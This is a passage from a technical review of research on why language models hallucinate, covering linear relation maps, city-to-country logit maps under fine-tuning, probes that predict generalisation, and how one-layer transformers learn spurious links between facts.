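Neither answer is clearly an overgeneralisation error. "United States" would be one if something in the name "Tedoso Hall" led the model to it through a pattern that holds for real landmarks. If the model gives the same country for every unknown landmark, the answer is closer to a default guess than an overgeneralisation. Changing the name would help distinguish these explanations. The invented executive might also reflect a pattern. Golan is an Israeli name and "Dalete" resembles dalet, a letter of the Hebrew alphabet, so the model may have matched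 the person to the company, though one example can't establish this.

How often the models answered depended heavily on the instruction. Without the request for a short phrase, Llama answered only 0.1% of the questions and the other three answered between 27% and 38%. The correlation held in those three (0.66 to 0.80). When Lu and colleagues told the models to answer only if they knew, Gemma and Qwen never hallucinated, Llama almost never did, and Mistral did so on 3.9% of questions, which left too few errors for a meaningful correlation. In Kim and colleagues' test, the model also confabulated much less often when it was allowed to abstain. A model can therefore abstain even when an answer is easily available.

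### Wrong answers about real entities

Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 answers about real entities that didn't match the dataset. They counted an answer as plausible if it was of the right kind and really existed. Of these answers, 81% were plausible, and the share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 across the four main models. Nike is a plausible developer for the iISO flash shoe, a mount on cameras, because Nike is a real company, but "Salomon Menuhin" is not a plausible father for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, because no publicly known person has that name.

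Part of this correlation probably comes from the definition. When a model names the wrong country, it nearly always names a real one, but a wrong guess at a father's name often matches no notable person. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct, for instance if a company has changed its chief executive since the dataset came out.

When the models answered a question about a real entity, they were also more often correct if the relation was more linear. Lu and colleagues speculate that a model needs fewer examples to learn a fact that fits a shared linear map.

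### Are linear relations just easier to guess?

A model can guess a common answer such as "soccer" or "United States" without using a linear map. If a relation has a few common answers, the model may easily produce one for an unknown subject, and a linear map may also be easy to fit. Linearity and hallucination would then rise together without one causing the other. The most lopsided relation is the continent of a landmark. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, dropped it from their analysis because 74% of the answers in the dataset are Antarctica. SyntHal includes it, but removing it barely changes the correlations.

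To test the rival explanation, Lu and colleagues tried to predict the hallucination rate for all 60 combinations of model and relation. They started with the model's identity and one statistic about the relation's answers in the dataset, then added Δcos. When the statistic was the share of the most common answer, adding Δcos raised the adjusted R² (roughly, the share of variation explained) from 0.52 to 0.65. The toughest control was the effective number of answers, exp(H), where H = −Σ p log p and p is the frequency of each answer. This number is 4 for four equally common answers and approaches 1 as one answer accounts for nearly all cases. With this control, adding Δcos raised the adjusted R² only from 0.61 to 0.65, and its contribution was no longer significant (p = 0.09).

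The two explanations therefore overlap heavily. The regression gives some support to linearity. Once Δcos is included, the total is about 0.65 whichever other statistic is used with it, so the effective number of answers adds almost nothing of its own. But there are only 15 relations, and the four models share the same answer statistics for each, so the 60 data points are not really independent and the reported p-values are probably too small.

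Rohweder and colleagues' results also suggest that having a small set of possible answers does not fully explain why a relation is linear. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the average number of subjects per answer was only weakly related to faithfulness (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.06). How strongly the subject alone evokes the answer was a much better predictor (rank correlation 0.74). They measured this from the model's hidden state for the subject in the prompt "{} is known for", which does not name a relation.

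This result makes answers about invented entities harder to interpret. The hidden state for France may already contain Paris, but Tedoso Hall is invented, so there is no correct country for its hidden state to contain. The map's output could then depend only on cues in the name or on the map's constant term. If it comes from the constant term, saying that the map produced the answer is nearly the same as saying that the model defaulted to a common one.

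Δcos has a related weakness, because a map can score well on direction by pointing to the region where constellations lie without distinguishing Scorpius from Orion. Constellations score 0.92 on Δcos and the countries of landmarks 0.94, but in GPT-J Hernandez and colleagues' maps matched the model's answers only 41% and 36% of the time. The models and methods differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Lu and colleagues checked Δcos against a version of faithfulness and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. On average, their maps also did 33 to 37 percentage points better than always giving the most common answer would, so they can't all be giving the same answer for every subject.

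Frequency is another possible common cause. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how often subjects and objects appear together in training text and the success of edits like the one that turned "trumpet" into "guitar". Relations in OLMo-7B became almost perfectly linear once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. A model may also answer readily about kinds of facts that were common in its training data, whether or not it uses a linear map. The association found by Lu and colleagues remained after they controlled for question length and for how real the invented names look, but they could not control for frequency because they had no access to their models' training data. Running SyntHal on an OLMo model would make this possible.

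### What would test the cause

Lu and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. They fitted each map on real entities and compared its quality with the model's behaviour on invented ones, but did not apply the map to the invented names. An easy next step would be to feed the hidden state of "Tedoso Hall" into the landmark map and check whether it returns "United States". A second test would be whether the map predicts which other invented landmarks the model places outside the United States. A good match would strengthen the case, but a shared default answer could still account for some of the match.

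Testing the cause requires changing the hidden state while the model answers, and Lu and colleagues name patching and steering as ways to do so. One test would reuse the edit from the Miles Davis experiment. The experimenter would take the part of Tedoso Hall's hidden state that the map reads, shift it towards Japan, and check whether the model places the hall there. Removing that part should make refusals more common for linear relations, but make little difference for questions about chief executives.

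Any such edit might also disturb whatever the model uses to recognise a familiar name, so the experiment needs a control edit of equal size in directions that do not affect the map's output. If that output comes mostly from the constant part of the map, editing the subject will change little. The experimenter would then have to intervene where the model processes the relation, for example by replacing the hidden state at "country" with one from a question about continents.

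## From city to country: how one answer drives another

Fine-tuning is another way to test what causes a false answer. An experimenter teaches a model one fact and checks whether its answer to a different question changes. If a model learns that a person lives in Shanghai, it should also answer that the person lives in China, even if the fine-tuning examples never mention China. A false answer that the model derives from another fact in this way is a compositional error.

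In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on open models, mainly from the Llama 3 family. They found that a linear map fitted before the fine-tuning helps predict whether the second answer will be right. In some cases, it also helps explain which wrong answer the model gives.

### A map from one set of answers to another

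Take the prompts "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". After the first, the model gives every city a logit, and after the second it gives every country one. Peng and colleagues asked how well the first set of logits predicts the second:

z_country(X) ≈ W · z_city(X) + b

Their lists contain 242 cities and 128 countries, so W is a table with 128 rows and 242 columns, and b contains one constant per country. In one model the weight from Shanghai to China is 0.50. If the Shanghai logit is 2 points higher for one person than for another, and all other cities' logits are the same, the map gives the first person a China logit 1 point higher. This map needs only the model's outputs, whereas the maps of Hernandez and colleagues start from a subject's hidden state.

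To fit W and b, the team sampled 10,000 values of X from the model's own vocabulary and ran both prompts on each. They fitted a linear regression on half of these inputs and tested it on the other half. Most items in a vocabulary are not names of people, so many of the sentences are as odd as "purple lives in the city of", but the method only needs inputs that change the logits. A Japanese first name, for example, would probably raise both Tokyo and Japan. The regression has 5,000 inputs to estimate 243 numbers for each country, which is far more data than Lu and colleagues had for each of their relations.

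Peng and colleagues released code that includes a smaller example with 1,000 inputs. In it, the five country names with the largest weights from Tokyo are Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium and "Nederland", the Dutch name for the Netherlands. The right country comes first, but nothing about Tokyo explains the other four.

### Strength and precision

To test how accurately such a map predicts the logits, Peng and colleagues correlated the predicted logit with the actual one across the test inputs. They did this separately for each country because the constant b differs between countries. If a model gives the United States a high logit and Samoa a low one whatever X is, the constants alone would predict which countries score high for any given X, even if the city made no difference. Within a single country b is fixed, so only the city logits can produce a correlation.

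From city to country, this correlation is 0.89. But the map could achieve a strong correlation without matching cities with their countries, for example by predicting Norway's logit from dozens of cities while giving Oslo hardly any weight. The team therefore also measured the precision of W, or how often its largest weights match real pairs. The correct country has the largest weight for 42% of cities and is among the top five for only 48%. In the other direction, 67% of countries have one of their own cities at the top.

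The individual weights mix geography and noise. Shanghai's largest weight goes to China. Oslo's goes to "CCCP", the Soviet Union's initials in Cyrillic, with Norway second. Seattle's top five are Uruguay, Serbia, Kosovo, Romania and Slovenia. Peng and colleagues list the ten strongest cities for each of 52 countries, and Cardiff appears in about two thirds of these lists, including those for Mongolia and Venezuela.

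In arithmetic, a correlation can be very strong without being precise. The correlation between "X+1=" and "X+2=" is 0.93, higher than for cities and countries, yet the right number never has the largest weight. If X+1 is 5, then X+2 is 6, but the largest weight from 5 goes to 5 and the second largest to 6. The same happens with 1 and 2. For 3, the right answer comes fourth, and for 4 it is not in the top five.

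The choice of inputs may explain this. If the values of X for the sums were also arbitrary vocabulary items, most of the prompts would resemble "purple+1=", which has no right answer. The numbers with high logits after that prompt will probably also have high logits after "purple+2=". A map that copies each number's logit unchanged would therefore predict those logits very well and still get every real sum wrong.

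### Teaching one fact and asking for another

In fine-tuning tests on Llama 3.2 3B, Peng and colleagues first checked whether training on one prompt changes the answers to the other linearly. If a training step changes the city logits by Δ, the map predicts that the country logits will change by about W · Δ. They correlated the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the outputs, and found a correlation of 0.79 from city to country and 0.87 from X+1 to X+2. So a step that teaches the model a city also pushes up the countries that W links to that city, whether or not they are correct.

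They then taught the model facts of one kind and asked for the related fact:

| Taught → asked | Correlation | Right answer has the largest weight | Related answer was right | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 42% | 53.70% | 0.78% |
| City in English → in Spanish | 0.70 | 91% | 39.10% | 0.41% |
| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | 0% | 0.00% | 9.09% |
| X+1 → X×2 | 0.73 | 10% | 8.18% | 9.09% |
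| City in English → in Chinese | 0.58 | 10% | 2.49% | 0.41% |
| Chief executive → company | 0.55 | 9% | 4.34% | 1.00% |
| Fruit → colour | 0.48 | 25% | 11.60% | 6.67% |
| Food → taste | 0.47 | 28% | 19.44% | 10.00% |

Teaching the model a person's city also taught it the right country in more than half of cases. Teaching it the country also taught it the right continent in 50.93% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But teaching it who a person's chief executive is rarely taught it which company the person works for.

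The model scores zero on X+1 → X+2, whereas guessing at random would be right about one time in eleven, so it must have been steered away from the right answer. Peng and colleagues report that teaching it "X+1=5" also makes 5 a likely answer to "X+2=". This is a compositional error but not an overgeneralisation error, because copying the answer from one sum to the other is never correct.

The same copying is often right between English and Spanish, because many cities have the same or nearly the same name in both languages. This probably explains part of the 91% precision on that pair, and the contrast with Chinese, where names look entirely different.

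Peng and colleagues conclude that generalisation is only substantial when correlation and precision are both high. The table supports this, but precision does most of the work. The English-Spanish pair and the X×2 pair have nearly the same correlation, and teaching one fact carried over to the other in the first pair and not in the second. A further comparison holds the correlation almost constant. The team sorted answer tokens by how complete their meaning is:

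| Type of token | Correlation | Right match among top five weights | Related answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete name, such as "USA" | 0.85 | 49% | 55.67% |
| One word of a longer name, such as "North" in "North America" | 0.86 | 10% | 2.00% |
| Part of a word, such as "Br" in "Brunei" | 0.87 | 0% | 0.00% |

Here the correlation is slightly higher where nothing carries over. Somebody who looked only at its strength would have no warning at all.

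### Indianapolis, Karnataka and Helsinki

The average of 54% hides different kinds of success and failure. Peng and colleagues looked at eight individual places. After learning that a person lives in one of them, the model named a country, and the team compared that country's weight with the weight of the right one and with the largest weight for that place. Six of the cases show the pattern:

| Place taught | Right country | Model's answer | Weight of right country | Weight of answer | Largest weight |
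|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | China | China | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Karnataka | India | India | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Indianapolis | USA | India | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Dresden | Germany | Israel | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Canberra | Australia | Canada | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Helsinki | Finland | Sweden | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Two things decide the answer in this account. One is the weight, and the other is the prior, meaning how likely the model found each country before it learned the new fact. A simplified version of the calculation, which ignores changes to the other cities' logits, is

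new logit of a country ≈ old logit + weight × rise in the city's logit

Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of Indianapolis by 10, a figure chosen for illustration. The map's actual weights would then lower the USA's logit by 0.5 and raise India's by 1.5. India would rank above the USA unless the USA started more than 2 points ahead. If the rise were 20, the USA would need a lead of more than 4. So the more firmly the model learns the true fact about Indianapolis, the more it favours the false one about India. The error comes from a wrong weight, though the prior may have played a small part too, because another country had a slightly larger weight (0.17) than India and still ranked below it.

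The model gave the right answer, India, for Karnataka, an Indian state that appears in the study's list of cities, even though Karnataka's largest weight is for Rwanda. With a rise of 10, Rwanda gains 5.6 points and India 3.4, so India stays ahead if it started more than 2.2 points ahead. A lead of 2.2 in logits means that India was about nine times as likely as Rwanda beforehand (e^2.2 ≈ 9), which is plausible for a country that appears so much more often in text. A test that only counts correct answers would not detect the bad weight.

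Helsinki shows the reverse. Finland has the largest weight, as it should, but the model answered Sweden, which Peng and colleagues explain by Finland's much lower prior. With a rise of 10 points, Finland gains 3.1 points on Sweden, so Sweden stays ahead only if the model gave it at least 22 times Finland's probability before the training. That seems a lot for two neighbouring countries. If the rise was only 3 points, a factor of 2.5 would be enough. So either the fine-tuning had a fairly small effect on Helsinki, or something besides the prior helped Sweden.

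The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If the prior causes the error, teaching the model the fact about Helsinki more firmly should eventually make Finland the top answer, because its weight is higher. For Indianapolis, more of the same training should make the error more stable. To correct it, the developer would have to teach the country explicitly or change the weight. The eight cases include no such test, but it would be simple to run.

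Whether Indianapolis is an overgeneralisation error depends on where its wrong weight comes from. Peng and colleagues suspect a superficial similarity between the names. That would be a real regularity, since Tunis is in Tunisia, Algiers in Algeria and Brasília in Brazil, and it would also explain why Canberra led to Canada. Some other weights fit this idea, with Perth the second strongest city for Peru, Columbus the second strongest for Colombia, and Spokane the fourth strongest for Spain. But the names Dresden and Israel have no such similarity, and a few matches among thousands of weights can arise by chance. A proper check would test whether, across all 242 cities and 128 countries, wrong weights are larger when the two names begin with the same letters.

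The Helsinki error looks more like a default guess than an overgeneralisation. The model had the right link from city to country but still gave an answer that is more common in general.

None of the eight results, right or wrong, necessarily reflects missing knowledge of geography. A 3-billion-parameter model can very probably answer "the United States" when asked directly where Indianapolis is. In these tests, the model had to use that knowledge while answering a question about a person, and the prompt did not mention Indianapolis.

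### Larger models and further training

Such links can survive the usual training that turns a base model into an assistant. Peng and colleagues fitted W and b on the base version of Llama 3 8B and found that the same maps still worked on the assistant version. Across ten pairs of prompts about objects, names and their attributes, the correlation fell for nine and rose for one. The largest falls were about 0.10, from 0.47 to 0.37 for food and taste and from 0.60 to 0.50 for animals and size. For names and countries it stayed at 0.67. Among versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the maps survived better in the larger models. The team also found persistent maps in Mistral 7B, which comes from a different developer.

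This kind of training teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Few of its examples are likely to be about which city is in which country, so it isn't surprising that the maps are still there afterwards. The result means that ordinary post-training is unlikely to correct a wrong weight by accident, but it doesn't show that training aimed at the weight would fail.

In the Llama 3 family, the precision of W rises clearly with model size for cities and countries, but not for chief executives and companies. The latter result fits Hernandez and colleagues' difficulty in finding any linear map for chief executives. Links between unrelated facts, such as a person's hobby and their mother's name, tend to be weaker in larger models.

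If precision predicts generalisation, larger models should make fewer errors like the one about Indianapolis. But this is an extrapolation, because the correlations cover models up to Llama 3 70B while the fine-tuning tests used the 3-billion-parameter model, and all of these models are at least two years old.

### Word vectors as a source of the links

Models with different internal designs showed similar correlations, so Peng and colleagues suspected a part that all language models share, the vectors for the tokens in their vocabulary. Models use these vectors to read tokens in and to score possible outputs, and some keep a separate set for each purpose. The team tested whether these vectors are enough to produce the effect.

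Researchers kept Llama 3's word vectors but removed everything between input and output, including all the attention layers. They replaced these parts with an operation that averages the vectors of the words in the prompt, followed by one small network with random starting weights. They trained this model on 1,024 pairs of statements that gave a person's city and the matching country. Then they taught it the cities of new people and asked for their countries, which it got right 97.66% of the time. Accuracy was 78.12% from country to continent, 58.59% from chief executive to company and 9.38% from X+1 to X+2.

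The researchers repeated the experiment with the countries swapped, so that Shanghai went with Japan, Tokyo with France and Paris with China. The amount of training was the same and the rule was just as regular, but accuracy on new people fell to 22.66%. When they replaced every name with its first letter, accuracy was 36.72%. If these three countries were the only options, guessing would give 33%, so the model with swapped countries did no better than chance and perhaps slightly worse. The network evidently could not learn an arbitrary pairing in a form that carried over to new people. Since it could do so for the true pairing, the vectors for Shanghai and China must already have had something in common that the network could use.

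This shows that the word vectors can be sufficient, but not that the complete model relies on them in the same way. The stripped-down model linked chief executives to companies 59% of the time, while the complete one did so only 4% of the time. The tasks were not identical, since the small network had practised on explicit pairs, but the results suggest that a link the vectors support may not appear in the full model.

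The model learns the vectors behind these links during pretraining, together with all its other weights, from text in which Shanghai and China often occur in similar places. A token's vector initially contains no information about its spelling. If the model does link "Indianapolis" to India because of the spelling, it must have learned that similarity from how the two tokens are used. Peng and colleagues leave open which properties of the training text produce strong or precise maps.

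### W as a warning before fine-tuning

Since the map comes from the model before fine-tuning, a developer could use it to look for likely errors in advance. For example, a company that wants to fine-tune a model on records of where its staff live could fit W, list the cities whose own country does not have the largest weight, and add examples that state the country for those cities.

The eight cases suggest an even simpler check, which is to flag any city whose largest weight is low. This does not require knowing the right country. In the three errors that Peng and colleagues attribute to wrong weights, the city's largest weight was between 0.10 and 0.17. In the other five cases it was between 0.42 and 0.58. A threshold of 0.3 would have flagged Indianapolis, Dresden and Canberra with no false alarms, but it would have missed Helsinki. The team chose these eight examples for illustration,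 so the true rate of false alarms could be much higher. Over all cities, success was more frequent when the weight on the right country was larger, but some cities with large weights still failed.

The Helsinki example shows that the weights need to be combined with the priors. The developer can read the priors from the model's logits and use the simplified formula above to combine them with the weights. How much the prior matters depends on how far fine-tuning raises the city's logit, which the developer can't know in advance.

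Any such check also has to improve on the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the model on a small sample and asking it for the countries. This takes more compute than a regression, but it measures the errors directly. W would be most useful for choosing which relations to examine when there are too many to test them all.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide better evidence, in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, that linear structure can predict the results of fine-tuning. They used 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations. From each relation they made a new one by giving every answer an arbitrary label. In the relation between places and continents, for instance, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on sentences from an invented novel in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab, then asked about places that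 were not in the training data, such as Munich. The training data did not include what the labels stood for, so a model could answer "crab" for Munich only by using what it had already learned about continents.

Before the fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could recover the original answer from the model's hidden states. The probe compresses the hidden state of a subject such as Munich to 16 numbers, z, and predicts the continent as softmax(Wz + b). It predicts an answer from the subject, whereas the map of Peng and colleagues predicts one set of answers from another. In every model, the better the probe did on a relation, the more that relation's labels carried over to new subjects, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 when Mehri and Schütze controlled together for the number of answers, the number of training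 subjects, how common the subjects are in text and how well the model recalled the original facts.

Recall predicted generalisation less well. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. A model may state a fact reliably and still be unable to draw inferences from it. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert. The location of Indianapolis may be one, if the model can state it when asked but cannot apply it to somebody who lives there.

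Mehri and Schütze also examined the mistakes. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia, so they checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich before the fine-tuning. The wrong answer matched one of the probe's top three for 21.5% of the errors. When they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its subjects to estimate how many matches were coincidence, the figure fell to 8.8%. For the original model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and, after shuffling, 7.3%. So the probe does contain some information about which wrong answer will appear, but most errors match none of its top three. A linear measure looks much more useful for deciding which relations to worry about than for predicting a particular false answer.

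Mehri and Schütze's finding that linear relations generalise better is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that models make up more answers for them. A relation that extends easily to new subjects will extend both to Munich, where the result is true, and to an invented landmark, where it can't be. Linearity by itself therefore indicates that what the model learns will spread to new subjects, but not whether the results will be correct. Judging that requires something like the precision of W, or knowledge of which subjects the model will meet.

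### Limits of the linear account

Both studies score only the first token of an answer. Peng and colleagues left out names that begin with part of a word, such as Brunei, and shortened South Korea to "South", which could also begin South Africa or South Sudan. The poor results for incomplete names show that this matters. The only longer name for which they found a precise weight and successful generalisation was Saudi Arabia, from Riyadh, and its first word is almost enough to identify the country. For most people, places and companies with longer names, a table of single tokens gives no reliable warning.

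The evidence on precision also rests on few relations. Measuring precision requires pairs of questions in which the first answer determines the second, as a city determines its country. A mother's name does not determine a father's name, so there is no correct pairing to compare W with. The comparison above covers only eight pairs of prompts, three of which start from the same list of English city names. Peng and colleagues have no general method for predicting which other pairs will have strong or precise maps.

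Interpreting a good fit is harder, because a regression can link city logits to country logits even if the model never works out the country from the city. Both prompts contain the same X, so anything about X that suggests Japan will raise the logit for Tokyo after one prompt and the logit for Japan after the other. This common cause makes the two sets of logits move together.

The fine-tuning tests go further than the regression because they change one answer and observe the other. They show that teaching the model a person's city affects its answer about the person's country, but two explanations remain possible. Training on "X lives in the city of Shanghai" might strengthen a route inside the model that leads from Shanghai to China. It could also change the model's representation of X to resemble those of people from China in general, and the model could then use that representation to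 answer both questions.

The explanations make different predictions. If there is a direct route, shifting the word vector for Indianapolis away from India before fine-tuning should make the answer "India" rarer, and the person's other attributes should change little. If the representation of X changes as a whole, a model that learns to place someone in Shanghai should also become more likely to say that they speak Chinese, work for a Chinese company and have parents with Chinese names, even though the training text mentioned none of this.

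## Linking facts that have no causal connection

When a model learns that someone lives in Shanghai, it can infer that the person lives in China because it already links the city to the country. Fine-tuning can also create new links. Suppose the fine-tuning text states that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in Paris. The model may then answer that Raul codes in Java. If the text had instead stated that Alice speaks French, the same kind of inference would have led the model to answer that Raul speaks French, which is a sensible guess.

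Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that one mechanism produces both answers. They call it out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts the model learned in training rather than from the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

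### How a model uses a fact it has just learned

Huang and colleagues built on an experiment about sensible inferences from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7B on sentences that place 20 invented people in 20 cities, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested it on prompts like "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". They ranked the 20 candidate answers from most to least probable, starting at 0, so random guessing would give the correct answer an average rank of 9.5. The correct answer's mean rank was 0.00, although the fine-tuning text did not mention languages.

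Feng and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo in some of the weights, and later layers, which already map Tokyo to Japanese, then use the output of those weights. If this is right, the new fact has to be stored early enough for the later layers to use it. When the new fact comes last in the chain, it should have to be stored late enough to use the output of earlier layers. For example, if the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the prompt asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, the model has to work out Tokyo before it can use the new fact.

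They tested this by keeping some of the 32 layers fixed during fine-tuning:

| Layers kept fixed | Mean rank, language of the person's city | Mean rank, mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In each of the first three rows, the model learned the new facts perfectly, but where it stored them determined what it could infer from them.

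The team also investigated how a model learns the step from Tokyo to Japanese. They gave each city a random animal and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 names, then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new names. The model often inferred the right animal for the new names if it had learned the cities before the animals, or both together, but it did much worse if it had learned the animals first. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model learns to derive one fact from another when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If it has not yet learned the city, it can only memorise the animal.

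To locate this new skill, they isolated the weight changes made during training on animals and added them to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The mean rank of the animals that fit the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control. So the changes encoded a link from city to animal that still worked when the people were paired with different cities.

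This account does not explain why some inference remained even when the animals came first. Feng and colleagues attribute this to an unknown second mechanism. The effects also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and they were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

Tokyo has no inherent connection to tigers, so this experiment already shows a model applying an arbitrary link to new people. Feng and colleagues count this as successful generalisation.

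### The same test with made-up links

Huang and colleagues used a similar design but treated arbitrary links as a source of hallucination. They divided 100 invented names into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared one fact and one "implication", such as being born in Brazil and coding in Assembly. The training text gave the fact for all 100 people but the implication for only 20, four in each group. The team then tested the model on the implications for the other 80.

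One set correctly paired cities with the languages people speak there. Another paired the same cities with the wrong languages, such as Tokyo with Marathi and Berlin with French. The other three linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to music. The five programming languages in the test were Python, Julia, Assembly, C and MATLAB. Java appears only in the paper's introductory example.

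The table gives the mean rank of the implication that the researchers had assigned, averaged over three runs:

| Model | City → real language | City → wrong language | Country → programming language | Profession → colour | Sport → music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
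| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

There were ten candidates, five countries (the facts) and five programming languages (the implications), ranked from 0, so a random order would give a mean rank of 4.5. But a model that has learned only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language, and so puts the five languages in random order ahead of the countries, would get a mean rank of 2. Only a mean rank clearly below 2 shows that the model linked the country to the particular language.

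By that standard, most of the made-up links spread to new people, with 17 of their 20 scores below 2 and ten below 1. Four examples per group were enough to produce this effect. However, Qwen did no better than a random order on the wrong languages, and its results varied widely between runs (the standard error was 2.33). OLMo's 1.84 for colours could come from guessing among colours. Every model did best with the real languages, probably because these agreed with what it had learned in pretraining.

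Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and type of link, and used the one that gave the best mean rank on the test itself. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can form such links at all, but the resulting scores overestimate how well models would do in ordinary fine-tuning. For scores just below 2, this selection may account for the whole difference from guessing.

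### A check with real names

In an appendix, the team repeated the test with 500 real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. They used a question-and-answer format, with questions such as "In what city was Antoine Richard born?", and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. This time the training text included the sport for half of the people. The mean ranks were 0.68 for Gemma, 1.36 for Mistral, 1.41 for OLMo, 2.29 for Llama and 3.30 for Qwen.

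If the candidates were again all the answers of both kinds, guessing among the ten sports would give a score of 4.5, and all five models did better. Llama's result is hard to interpret because its reported standard error of 4.26 must be a mistake. Three non-negative scores that average 2.29 have a standard error of at most 2.29.

The names are real, but the link between birthplace and sport is still artificial. The check therefore shows that the effect persists with a new format and familiar names, but not that models pick up the weaker correlations in ordinary text, where people from one town play many sports.

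### Why a small model fills in the blank

To explain why a few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. If its attention weights are fixed, the logit of an answer a for a subject s and a relation r is the sum of two entries in a table W:

logit(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

When the model is asked what Raul codes in, the entry for "Java" and "codes in" raises the score for Java, but it raises the scores for other programming languages just as much. Only the entry for "Java" and "Raul" can single out Java. The training text never states what Raul codes in, so many values of this entry fit it equally well.

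In a transformer, W is the product of two matrices, W_O·W_Vᵀ. The value matrix W_V turns a token into a vector, and the output matrix W_O turns that vector into scores for the answers. Researchers who study transformers mathematically often merge the two into one matrix, because both versions can represent the same tables. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 20 groups of four subjects, giving the implication for only one member of each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices also got the implications right for the other three members.

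The difference comes from gradient descent, the procedure that changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. When many tables fit the data, gradient descent tends towards one that is small in a certain sense. The measure of size depends on the version:

- With a merged matrix, it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
- With separate matrices, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. These are the strengths of the patterns that make up a table, as in the example of oaks and pines.

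The nuclear norm arises because gradient descent keeps both matrices small. To store a pattern of strength s, each matrix can hold a factor of √s, and half the sum of their squares is (s + s)/2 = s. In the merged matrix, the same pattern adds s² to the squared Frobenius norm. With separate matrices, one pattern of strength 2 therefore has the same penalty as two patterns of strength 1. With a merged matrix, its penalty is twice theirs. Separate matrices thus lower the relative penalty for covering many entries with one strong pattern.

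A table with three known entries and a blank x illustrates the effect:

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The two norms favour different values of x:

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 and 0.28 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.28 and 0.22 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

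The Frobenius norm is smallest when x is 0, because any other value adds a square to the sum. The nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, because Alice's and Raul's rows are then identical and a single pattern accounts for the whole table. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "speaks French". Huang and colleagues argue mainly on this basis that a model can learn spurious links as readily as causal ones.

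### The bound

In the full problem, the training data don't fix the entries of W. They require a margin, meaning that the logit of the right answer must exceed that of every wrong one. Scale the table so that the smallest margin among the training facts is 1. Huang and colleagues proved that in the table with the smallest nuclear norm, the margin for an implication left out of training is at least

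min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of people in a group whose implication appears in the training text, and m_test is the number whose implication does not. With one training and three test subjects, the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. With four and 16, as in the tests on large models, it is 0.5. With one training and 100 test subjects, it is still 0.1. For the merged matrix, the margin between answers of the right kind is zero, so the model gives all 20 implications the same logit. Nichani and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model on a plateau, where the output depended on the relation but not on the subject.

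Even a small positive margin can lead to a confident answer, because logits keep growing as training continues. If the smallest margin for a training fact reaches 10, the margin for an implication about one of the three test subjects is at least 5.8. With 39 wrong answers, the model then gives the assigned answer a probability of at least 89%.

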